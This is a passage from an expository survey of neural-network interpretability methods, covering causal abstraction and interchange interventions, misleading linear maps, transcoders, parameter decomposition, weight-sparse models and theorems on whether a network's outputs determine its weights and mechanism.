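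The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training and even before it began, while the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only when training was complete. A high IIA from a linear map is therefore better evidence that the model has learned something than a high IIA from a non-linear map. Even so, the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also perform part of the computation themselves.

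Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it refutes causal abstraction. They compare it to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. In their view, a network does implement, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem assigns to it, because the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm describes. But few of these implementations explain much. People usually want an explanation that also covers new inputs, later training, and versions of the task that nobody has tried. If φ is unrelated to how the network works, it will be little help with these.

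They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child checks each pair and compares the results, she should also succeed with pictures of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. We learn something about the child from an algorithm that predicts such successes that we don't learn from a map fitted to her past answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also find it reassuring that the required maps were hard to find, saying that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. In the experiments, these networks failed for only one algorithm, which copies part of the input to the output stage and whose IIA stayed at about 50%. They easily learned maps for the other algorithms. The demand for successful predictions is the stronger part of the reply, but it means that IIA alone no longer determines whether an algorithm explains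 the network. Researchers also have to show that the same alignment holds in situations they did not use to find it.

### Whether linear maps deserve special treatment

Restricting φ to linear maps would be principled if there were independent reasons to think that networks store variables linearly. One reason is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use a variable that a weighted sum can extract. Neuroscientists often make the same argument about brains. Interpretability researchers have also used linear maps to find variables in many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment analysis. But those studies searched only with linear maps, so they could not have found variables stored in any other way.

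Some small networks are known exceptions to linear encoding. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat their input. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's length. Linear maps cannot separate symbol from position in such a code. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model. Some models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Sutter and colleagues count these shapes as evidence against linearity, but others reply that the shapes still lie within linear subspaces that a researcher could swap as a whole.

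Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, with more support in some tasks than in others, but nobody has established it in general. Causal abstraction alone can't establish it, because the result depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps because these closely followed the Pythia model's progress, but they admit that they can't turn this inclination into an argument. They recommend deciding case by case.

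### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can mislead in their own way, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network of three hidden units. The network simply returns its input, x. Its first unit copies x but has no connection to the output. The second affects the output but is always zero, so the pathway through it is dormant. The third copies x and passes it on. The output is:

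output = 2h₂ + h₃

For x = 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). If a researcher replaces the third unit's value in the first run with its value from the second, the output is 5, as expected. She also gets 5 if she instead swaps the activations' component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so this swap adds 2 to each, the units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap takes information from h₁, which the network ignores, and sends it through h₂, a pathway the network never uses. The matching output would lead her to conclude, wrongly, that the network keeps x along the diagonal and uses it from there.

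Makelov and colleagues suggest tests for this illusion. A researcher can remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeat the swap with what is left. In the example, only h₂ would remain, and swapping it would do nothing because it is zero for every input. The researcher can also check how much each part varies across ordinary inputs, because a dormant part will hardly vary.

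Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that a swap is not wrong just because it uses something that doesn't affect the output. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the paper it answered. A network need not store a variable only in directions that later layers read. If a network stored x equally in two units but later layers read only one of them, the diagonal between the units would be a fair description of where x is, even though one unit had no effect. The reply also suggested that some of the reported illusions might come from how they were evaluated, and that whether a swap counts as an illusion depends on what one means by a cause.

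The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The three-unit network is clearly a case of illusion because h₂ never varies in normal use, and the reply's point applies best where both parts vary. The difficult cases are in large models, where a direction may be nearly dormant or may be active only on some inputs.

### Features that borrow a pathway

Later work found that the pathway need not be dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a map that connects two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can combine this neuron with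 the direction that controls singular and plural. The model normally continues both "the man" and "the woman" with a singular verb such as "is". If a researcher runs it on "the man" and swaps in the combined value from "the woman", "is" changes to "are", as though the model chose verbs by gender.

In practice, they didn't need an extra neuron. They trained a map on Pythia-1B that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and it made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Nobody would propose that algorithm, so finding it would do little harm. Their other example is more worrying because it looks plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to the tens column, and researchers had suggested that language models might have a variable for the carry. The same kind of map found an apparent carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B that responded to swaps as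 expected. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing two random dimensions. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model adds without that variable.

*Parasite Features* also proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a suitable rotation also exists. Restricting φ to linear maps therefore does not rule out false alignments. Plotting the model's output across the two dimensions can help distinguish them from genuine ones. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the false features, the direction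 that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

### Parts with more effect than the whole

Published results contain a related puzzle. A direction found by distributed alignment search often changes a model's output more than copying the model's entire state at the same place. In one study of sentiment, swapping a single direction scored 109.8% on a scale where swapping everything scored exactly 100%. Researchers have tended to read a larger effect as a sign that they have isolated the variable more cleanly. Dormant pathways offered one explanation for such an excess, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general one. If a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation:

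effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole state

Changing part of the state can move the output further than changing all of it only if changing the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one of their examples, changing a small model's state along a learned direction moved its verdict on a movie review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. By this equation, the change in the rest of the state must have moved the verdict back by about twice the effect of replacing the review.

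Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the map. The usual training goal is to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which favors directions with exaggerated effects. They changed only the goal, training the map to match the effect of replacing the whole input. In fourteen models, the effects of the learned directions just before the output then fell from far above that target to close to it. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state next to every learned effect, since copying involves no training and shows what the network itself does with the information there. Interchange-intervention accuracy can miss the problem because it records only whether the answer changed to the predicted one, so a swap that pushes the answer three times too far can still get full credit.

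## The view that the parts must correspond

A network can appear to follow almost any algorithm if researchers are free to choose how its activations translate into the algorithm's variables. The strictest view of surrogates removes much of that freedom. On this view, a surrogate explains how the target network works only if its parts correspond to parts of the network and affect one another as those parts do. This view comes from a debate about models of the brain.

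### The mapping requirement

Neuroscientists have equations that predict a phenomenon accurately without referring to anything in the brain that produces it. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such an equation only redescribes the phenomenon. To explain it, a model has to meet their model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, known as 3M, which has two conditions:

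1. The model's variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism.
2. The dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts.

The formula n(n+1)/2 fails the first condition as a model of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, because the loop never multiplies n by n + 1. A model can also meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a loan network computes the ratio of debt to income, but its output doesn't depend on that ratio. A surrogate whose output does depend on the ratio would have a variable that corresponds to something in the network, but it would misrepresent the ratio's role there.

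In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) describes the kind of model that supporters of this view most firmly reject. A global model, as she calls it, is a single rule that gives a system's outputs for its inputs and treats the system as a black box. A surrogate has internal parts, but researchers who have compared only its outputs with the network's have tested it only as a global model.

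### Mappings no looser than those between two brains

The 3M requirement does not specify how closely the parts have to match. Requiring each unit of a model to match one neuron would be too strict, since even two people's brains do not match neuron for neuron. The estimated number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, therefore add two conditions. The model must be runnable, meaning that it can perform the task on new inputs, which helps to show that it has not left out anything the task needs. And the mapping between the model and an animal's brain must be of the same kind as the mapping between the brains of two animals of that species. For the later visual areas of monkeys, neuroscientists often use a linear mapping:

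nᵢᵀ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼˢ(x)

Here nᵢᵀ(x) is the response of neuron i in animal T to an image x, the nⱼˢ(x) are the responses of neurons in the same area of animal S, and the a's are fixed weights. Under such mappings, the same area in two monkeys looks more alike than two different areas in one monkey, so the mappings allow for individual differences but still distinguish one area from another. Cao and Yamins regard linearity as provisional. Their rule is to use the strictest class of mappings that still accommodates the differences between animals, which in the retina may be close to one-to-one.

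This rule excludes some models that have the right outputs. Mathematicians have proved that a network with one very large hidden layer can approximate anything a deep network computes. As Cao and Yamins point out, even if such a network performed a visual task perfectly, the mapping from its one layer to a series of brain areas would be nothing like the mapping from one monkey to another.

A similar rule could limit the mappings between a surrogate and its target. Researchers could train several networks of the target's design from different random starting weights, find the strictest mappings that align them, and allow no looser mapping for the surrogate. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) did the first part of this with image networks in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. Linear mappings aligned the networks' activations only moderately well, although the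 values just before the nonlinear function were almost linearly related. The team therefore tried undoing the nonlinear function, applying a linear mapping, and then applying the function again.

This mapping predicted one network's activations from another's nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained for the purpose, and it was better at telling layers apart. Matching individual units was too strict and often missed matches between the same layer in two networks, while the seven-layer network was so flexible that it made different layers look alike. Thobani and colleagues also require the mapping to work in both directions, as it does between two animals, so a surrogate that could be predicted from the target but couldn't be used to predict it would fail.

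The approach would be expensive for a large language model because it requires training the model several times. If those training runs produced different algorithms, the mappings needed to align them might also be too loose to distinguish the algorithms. The limit would also barely test what happens inside a single MLP layer. The layer and its transcoder both begin by taking many weighted sums of the same incoming vector, so each set of sums is normally a linear function of the other. If the layer's nonlinear function can be inverted, the mapping that worked for the image networks would predict the transcoder's features from the layer's neurons, whatever features the transcoder had learned. The rule is better at detecting a surrogate whose stages differ from the target's.

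### Replacing a network one layer at a time

Transcoders preserve the target's stages to some extent, because researchers train each one to reproduce the output of a particular layer. In an informal 2025 note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Chris Olah of Anthropic argues that this limits how far a replacement model's mechanism can diverge from the original's. He compares it to sorting. Many programs can sort a list, but two that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same program.

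Suppose two programs sort the list 3, 2, 1. One swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, so the list becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. The other finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, which gives 1, 2, 3 immediately. Both programs produce the same final list, but their lists differ after the first swap. A replacement model with accurate transcoders closely matches the original network's intermediate results after every layer. Each transcoder also computes a layer's output from its input with only one nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a roundabout method.

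The argument is persuasive about the order of the stages but weaker about what happens within each one, because one layer of a network does far more than one swap in a sorting program. Olah himself built a small example in which a transcoder memorized an input that the original network processed like any other.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken the argument further, because a feature that writes to several layers can skip steps. Imagine a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. Its first layer computes p, which is 1 when a and b are both 1. Its second layer computes q, which is 1 when p and c are both 1. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce both layers with two features that read the inputs directly:

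- ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is active only when all three inputs are 1, and writes p to the first layer's output and q to the second's.
- ReLU(a + b − c − 1) is active only when a and b are 1 and c is 0, and writes p to the first layer's output.

The surrogate has the correct values of p and q after each layer, but q depends on p only in the network. If a researcher set p to 0 after the first layer, q would change in the network and stay the same in the surrogate. The surrogate therefore meets the first condition of 3M, which concerns variables, but fails the second, which concerns dependencies. Training could favor this solution because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer features are active. When all three inputs are 1, this surrogate uses one active feature, whereas a surrogate that followed the network's two steps would use two.

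*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a small logical network whose mechanism was known. A longer post about the same work gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different mechanisms for the same behavior. In those cases, at least one of the two accounts must be wrong or seriously incomplete, even if both surrogates match the model's outputs.

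### Dividing up the original weights

Another approach avoids training new layers and tries to divide the target's own weights into meaningful parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method of this kind, called parameter decomposition. They treat all the network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

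θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original network's weights. This is a stricter requirement than matching its outputs, since networks with different weights can behave identically. But many sets of components have the same sum, so the network should also need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

To train the components, Braun and colleagues estimate how much each one affects the output for a given input. They then build a network from only the most influential components and adjust these until the network's output matches the original's. They penalize components that read or write more directions than necessary. In one test, on a small network that compressed 40 inputs into 10 hidden units, the method recovered a component for each input. The components' weights pointed in almost exactly the right direction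 (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6% too small. In another test, the method separated 100 functions that a network computed with only 50 neurons, though some components also computed part of a second function. Training was sensitive to its settings, especially in the smallest networks.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same aims but changed the method for deciding which components an input needs. It trains a second network to estimate how much of each component can be removed, and tests those estimates by removing random amounts of the components that seem unnecessary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made this test harder and applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

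They give an example of why it is not enough for the components to sum to the original weights. Suppose someone invents, for each training input, a separate component that produces the right output, then adds a final component to make the total equal the original weights. Each input needs only one component, but the components amount to a table of memorized answers, which can be found without looking inside the network.

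Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring that the components an input does not need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. For each component they use a multiplier:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the component's estimated importance for the input, from 0 to 1, and r is any number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 stays at full strength whatever r is, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by any value in that range. An adversary searches for the values of r that do the most damage, and training adjusts the components to withstand them. The table of answers would fail because bringing back the components for other inputs would interfere with the answer.

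The method divided the model's weights into about 10,000 regularly used components, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. With all the components present, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only those judged important, it did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same accuracy when each had its usual training, but this advantage disappeared when the training goals were matched.

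The resistance to removals was limited. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search and 40.2 when it had 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components had a very large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think perfect resistance is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny accidental effects from parts that play no real role, but they do not know how much resistance is enough. Their diagrams show how strongly one component influenced another on a given input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. The components are real parts of the network's weights, but the account of how they depend on one another is incomplete.

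### Scaling up, and what gets dropped

Dividing up a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by looking only for the components that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-layer language model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the published decomposition needed. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other text.

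Tue Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, worked with much larger models by basing their decomposition less strictly on the weights. They argue that the weights alone do not determine which decomposition is right, and use the model's activations to narrow the choice. To test whether the components made sense, they showed a language model four pieces of text that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one table of weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the language model chose correctly 57% of the time with their components and 22% with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

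Cao, Pruinelli and Thai require their components only to reproduce the output of the chosen weight matrix on the activations that the model normally produces, not to add up to the original weights. They tried adding the earlier method's requirements, but the effects were mixed or negative. But if the components don't have to add up to the original weights, they are again a trained imitation, and a transcoder is a special case of the method. Editing the model itself gives better support for the components. Removing selected components from the Qwen weights produced a change that was concentrated on the intended features 11 times as strongly as the change from removing random ones.

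### Sparse networks with bridges to dense ones

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the surrogate's parts readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

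They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar ability. The quotation mark circuit had nine connections. In it, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

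Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same errors. This is some evidence of a shared mechanism, because nobody trained the sparse model to copy the dense models' mistakes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of weights in dense models.

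A readable sparse model is still a different network from the dense one. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. They trained the bridges to translate accurately. They also used hybrid runs that began in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other, and the output of these runs had to match the dense model's. The sparse model's activations therefore have to correspond to the dense model's at each bridge and, once translated, be usable by the dense model's remaining layers.

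They then changed the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. In the first experiment, they altered the channel that records the type of quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they altered a channel that signals that a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

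These interventions are on the dense model, but there are only two, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. The bridges are also trained maps, which Sutter and colleagues showed can connect a property of the input to an unrelated direction that controls the output. The change in quotation marks does not rule this out. Like a transcoder, the sparse model could also compute differently from the dense one between two bridges.

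Computation is a further obstacle, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues also report that sparse models remain difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect to explain a frontier model completely in this way. They suggest building bridged models for narrow but important kinds of behavior, such as deception.

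### The defense of idealization

Some philosophers think the demand for matching parts rests on a misunderstanding of how models explain. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to the charge that explanations made after the fact are mere rationalizations of what an AI system did. He compares these explanations to idealized scientific models, which deliberately distort their subjects but still help people understand them. He thinks an explanation can give adequate understanding of a network without being perfectly faithful to it or using a similar algorithm.

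Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, so an explanation should not be rejected just because it is partly false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. But Sullivan also gives an example of a bad distortion, from a Dutch health institute's 2021 model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads traveled only five kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

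Ross (2015) raises a related objection to 3M in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, arguing that some models in neuroscience are better understood as minimal models. A minimal model explains why different systems behave alike, and it does so by leaving out the details in which they differ. Ross presents this as a problem for Kaplan and Craver, who also hold that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail.

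The strict view is compatible with much of this. Cao and Yamins want the least detailed description that still captures what matters for the task, and require only that its parts correspond to something in the system described. Minimal models also have a different purpose. They can explain why many networks make the same error without describing how any one of them computes its answers, but a claim about a particular network's mechanism must describe how that network does so.

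Distortions are harder to accommodate than omissions. Physicists can trust the ideal gas law at low pressure because they know why the size of molecules hardly matters there. Critics of the nitrogen model could object to its treatment of roads because people can separately investigate how far pollution travels. Both judgments relied on knowledge from outside the model. Someone who studies a network through a surrogate often has no such knowledge of the network's mechanism, so they cannot tell from a good fit whether a distortion is harmless. To find out, they have to examine the network itself, as the strict view requires.

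One difficulty for the strict view is deciding which parts to compare. A list of every neuron and weight corresponds perfectly to the network, but Braun and colleagues point out that it is too long to be useful and that its units often mix several functions. Any shorter account leaves something out. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this and are willing to ignore circuits that affect the output only under very rare combinations of removals. They describe the resulting account as mostly, not completely, faithful to the mechanism. Researchers can estimate the effect of this simplification by restoring or removing the neglected parts in the original network and measuring how much the output changes.

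## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Researchers can compare a surrogate's outputs, its responses to interventions and its parts with those of the target network. Each comparison can rule out some mechanisms, but none guarantees that only one will remain. A mechanism is identifiable if the allowed evidence leaves exactly one candidate explanation, apart from harmless relabelling such as renumbering the neurons. For certain networks, mathematicians have proved that outputs alone leave one candidate. Yet researchers who could see every weight of some very small networks found tens of thousands of possible explanations. The two findings are compatible because they concern different evidence and different sets of candidates.

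### When outputs determine the weights

Héctor Sussmann proved a result of this kind in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. Their nonlinear function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With a single input x, such a network computes:

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight bᵢ, adds its bias cᵢ, applies tanh, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight aᵢ. The network's output is the sum of these products plus a bias d. A network is minimal if no network of the same kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Sussmann's theorem is that two minimal networks with the same output for every x have the same weights and biases, except that the units may be in a different order and some may have the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ all flipped. For example, 2tanh(3x) = −2tanh(−3x), because flipping the sign of the input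 to tanh flips the sign of its output.

*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) sketches a proof for such networks that extends tanh to complex numbers, where it becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. The positions of these points depend on a unit's incoming weight and bias. For 2tanh(3x), which has no bias, the nearest points are π/6 from zero, so the weight must be 3 or −3. In a minimal network, the units cannot cancel all of one another's infinite points, so some remain in the function the whole network computes.

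The theorem does not hold without minimality. The two-unit network 5tanh(3x) − 3tanh(3x) equals 2tanh(3x), as does any pair of units with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weights that add up to 2. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a procedure that removes or merges redundant units, flips signs until every incoming weight is positive, and sorts the remaining units. Two tanh networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure turns both into the same network. It turns both the two-unit network and −2tanh(−3x) into 2tanh(3x).

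If an engineer had trained the two-unit network, someone who saw only its outputs could work out the simplest network that produces them, but not the one she trained. Farrugia-Roberts points out that networks with redundant units are a vanishingly small fraction of possible networks. But training does not choose weights at random, and it may produce redundant networks more often than random choice would.

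Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks with many layers. For these networks, knowing the output for every input determines the number of layers, their sizes, and the weights and biases, up to the same reordering and sign flips. The theorem requires every unit to connect to every unit in the next layer, and it excludes some combinations of weights and biases. For example, two units in a layer must not have biases with the same absolute value, and their weights from the same earlier unit must not have a simple ratio such as 1/2. Fefferman also presented the result in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). Vlačić and Bölcskei later removed most of these conditions. They allow connections that skip layers, and require only that every unit contribute to the output and that no unit duplicate another, with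 or without its signs flipped.

### Networks built from ReLU

Much depends on the nonlinear function. Vlačić and Bölcskei give the example of a clipped ReLU, ρ, which returns 0 for negative numbers, 1 for numbers above 1, and any number in between unchanged. It satisfies:

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

One unit can therefore become two without any change in the output, and repeating the replacement gives infinitely many networks for the same function.

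Rescaling a ReLU unit's input and output weights can leave the network's function unchanged, since 2ReLU(3x) = 6ReLU(x). In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) constructed, for every design in which no layer is wider than the one before, a network whose function is preserved only by reordering and rescaling its units. Their proof doesn't show that a typical trained network has this property.

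Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, recovered actual networks from their outputs. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. The boundaries between regions lie where a neuron switches on or off. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on inputs along many straight lines, and find the points where the slope of the output changes.
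2. Around each point, work out the flat piece of boundary on which it lies.
3. Pick out the boundaries that stay flat everywhere. These belong to first-layer neurons, and their equations give the neurons' weights, up to scale and sign.
4. Follow the other boundaries to the places where they bend. A boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two neurons.

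Rolnick and Körding tested the method on the first layer of networks with several hidden layers, and on the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. It recovered the weights very accurately from both trained and untrained networks. The networks were small, with ten neurons in most layers, and the method would fail if noise were added to the outputs.

It also missed a few second-layer weights, and sometimes no method could have found them. Suppose the first layer contains ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron computes:

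ReLU(ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x))

The suppressed neuron is off for every positive w when x is positive, and w multiplies zero when x is negative, so we cannot tell from the outputs how strongly one neuron suppresses the other. Rolnick and Körding show that ReLU networks with additional ambiguities have a nonzero chance of occurring when weights are random, and *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) cites evidence that such ambiguities may take many forms.

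An older theorem, which Rudolf Kalman proved in the 1960s, shows how outputs can determine some features of a mechanism but not others. It concerns linear systems that carry a list of numbers, the state s, from one moment to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Buₜ

yₜ = Csₜ

Here u is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. If two such minimal systems start at zero and give the same output for every input, an invertible linear map turns the state of one into the state of the other. The outputs therefore determine how many numbers the state contains, but not which numbers they are. For example, a system that tracks position and velocity can have the same outputs as one that tracks their sum and difference. A tanh network does not allow this mixing because it applies tanh to each unit separately.

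### Why the theorems do not cover surrogates

These theorems compare networks of the same kind, but a surrogate is usually a different kind of model from the original network. A transcoder has many more units than the MLP layer it imitates, and a decision tree has no units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that networks of different designs can compute the same function, which engineers rely on when they shrink a network by removing parts.

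The theorems also assume that the outputs agree exactly, but real surrogates agree only approximately, and often exact agreement is impossible. A transcoder made of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so it cannot exactly reproduce an MLP layer with a smooth nonlinearity, such as those in GPT-2. Close agreement may not determine the weights. For x between −1 and 1, 10tanh(0.01x) and 20tanh(0.005x) differ by less than 0.000003, although the second network's outgoing weight is twice the first's and its incoming weight is half the first's. At x = 1,000, the first returns about 10 and the second about 20.

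That example also depends on a limited range of inputs. Vlačić and Bölcskei warn that their results assume knowledge of the function on its whole domain, and that a finite sample can only increase the number of networks that fit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives one reason, which is that if the data never vary in some direction, the first layer's weights can change freely in that direction without affecting any output on the data. Suppose every loan applicant in a sample has as many credit cards as bank accounts. A network that doubles the number of accounts and a network that adds accounts to cards then give the same outputs.

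Even when a theorem applies, it shows only that the weights can be recovered. Researchers who study an open network already have the weights and want to know what mechanism those weights implement.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether full access to a network is enough to single out one explanation. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network was small enough for a computer to go through its possible explanations. Each explanation had to specify both an algorithm and where in the network each step happens.

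One of the two searches, the circuit-first search, removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. It then listed the ways to read each circuit. A reading assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that divides its activations into "true" and "false". The reading is valid if these assignments fit the activations on the test inputs.

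The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues accepted a mapping from the formula to neurons only if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas but found 159 perfect mappings. Each formula had some, so interventions did not show even which of the two the network followed.

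As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

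By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell between one gate and four, then showed no clear change. They had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

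To see whether the problem was limited to logic gates, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behavior of those layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these, so if the earlier layers have at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

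### How different the explanations are

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list many of the explanations of another XOR network, including all 24 readings of one of its circuits. In some of these readings, a first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs are true". In others, which use a higher activation threshold, it computes "neither input is true". Both thresholds fit because the neuron's activation is at a middle level when only one input is true. The neuron could therefore be carrying a count of the true inputs. A logic gate has only two values, so each reading would capture only part of that count, and the two may be compatible.

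The algorithm-first search on that network covered 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. These form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which results they negate. For example, one formula has a neuron compute "A and B" where its partner has the same neuron compute "not both". Many people would call that relabelling. The pairs differ mainly in that one adds a redundant check that at least one input is true.

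Some disagreements are still real. The mappings differ over whether the first or the third neuron in the first layer holds "A or B", and an engineer who wanted to edit that quantity would need to know which one does. The evidence was also limited because XOR has only four possible inputs. Even with added noise, two explanations can disagree in only a few distinct situations.

### Queries, candidates and error

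*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a framework that can account for both the theorems and the enumeration. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer questions about the network, and it asks researchers to make three choices:

- The queries, μ, are the questions that the explanation has to answer, together with how much each one counts. A query might ask for the network's output on some input, or for the output after someone sets a neuron to 1.
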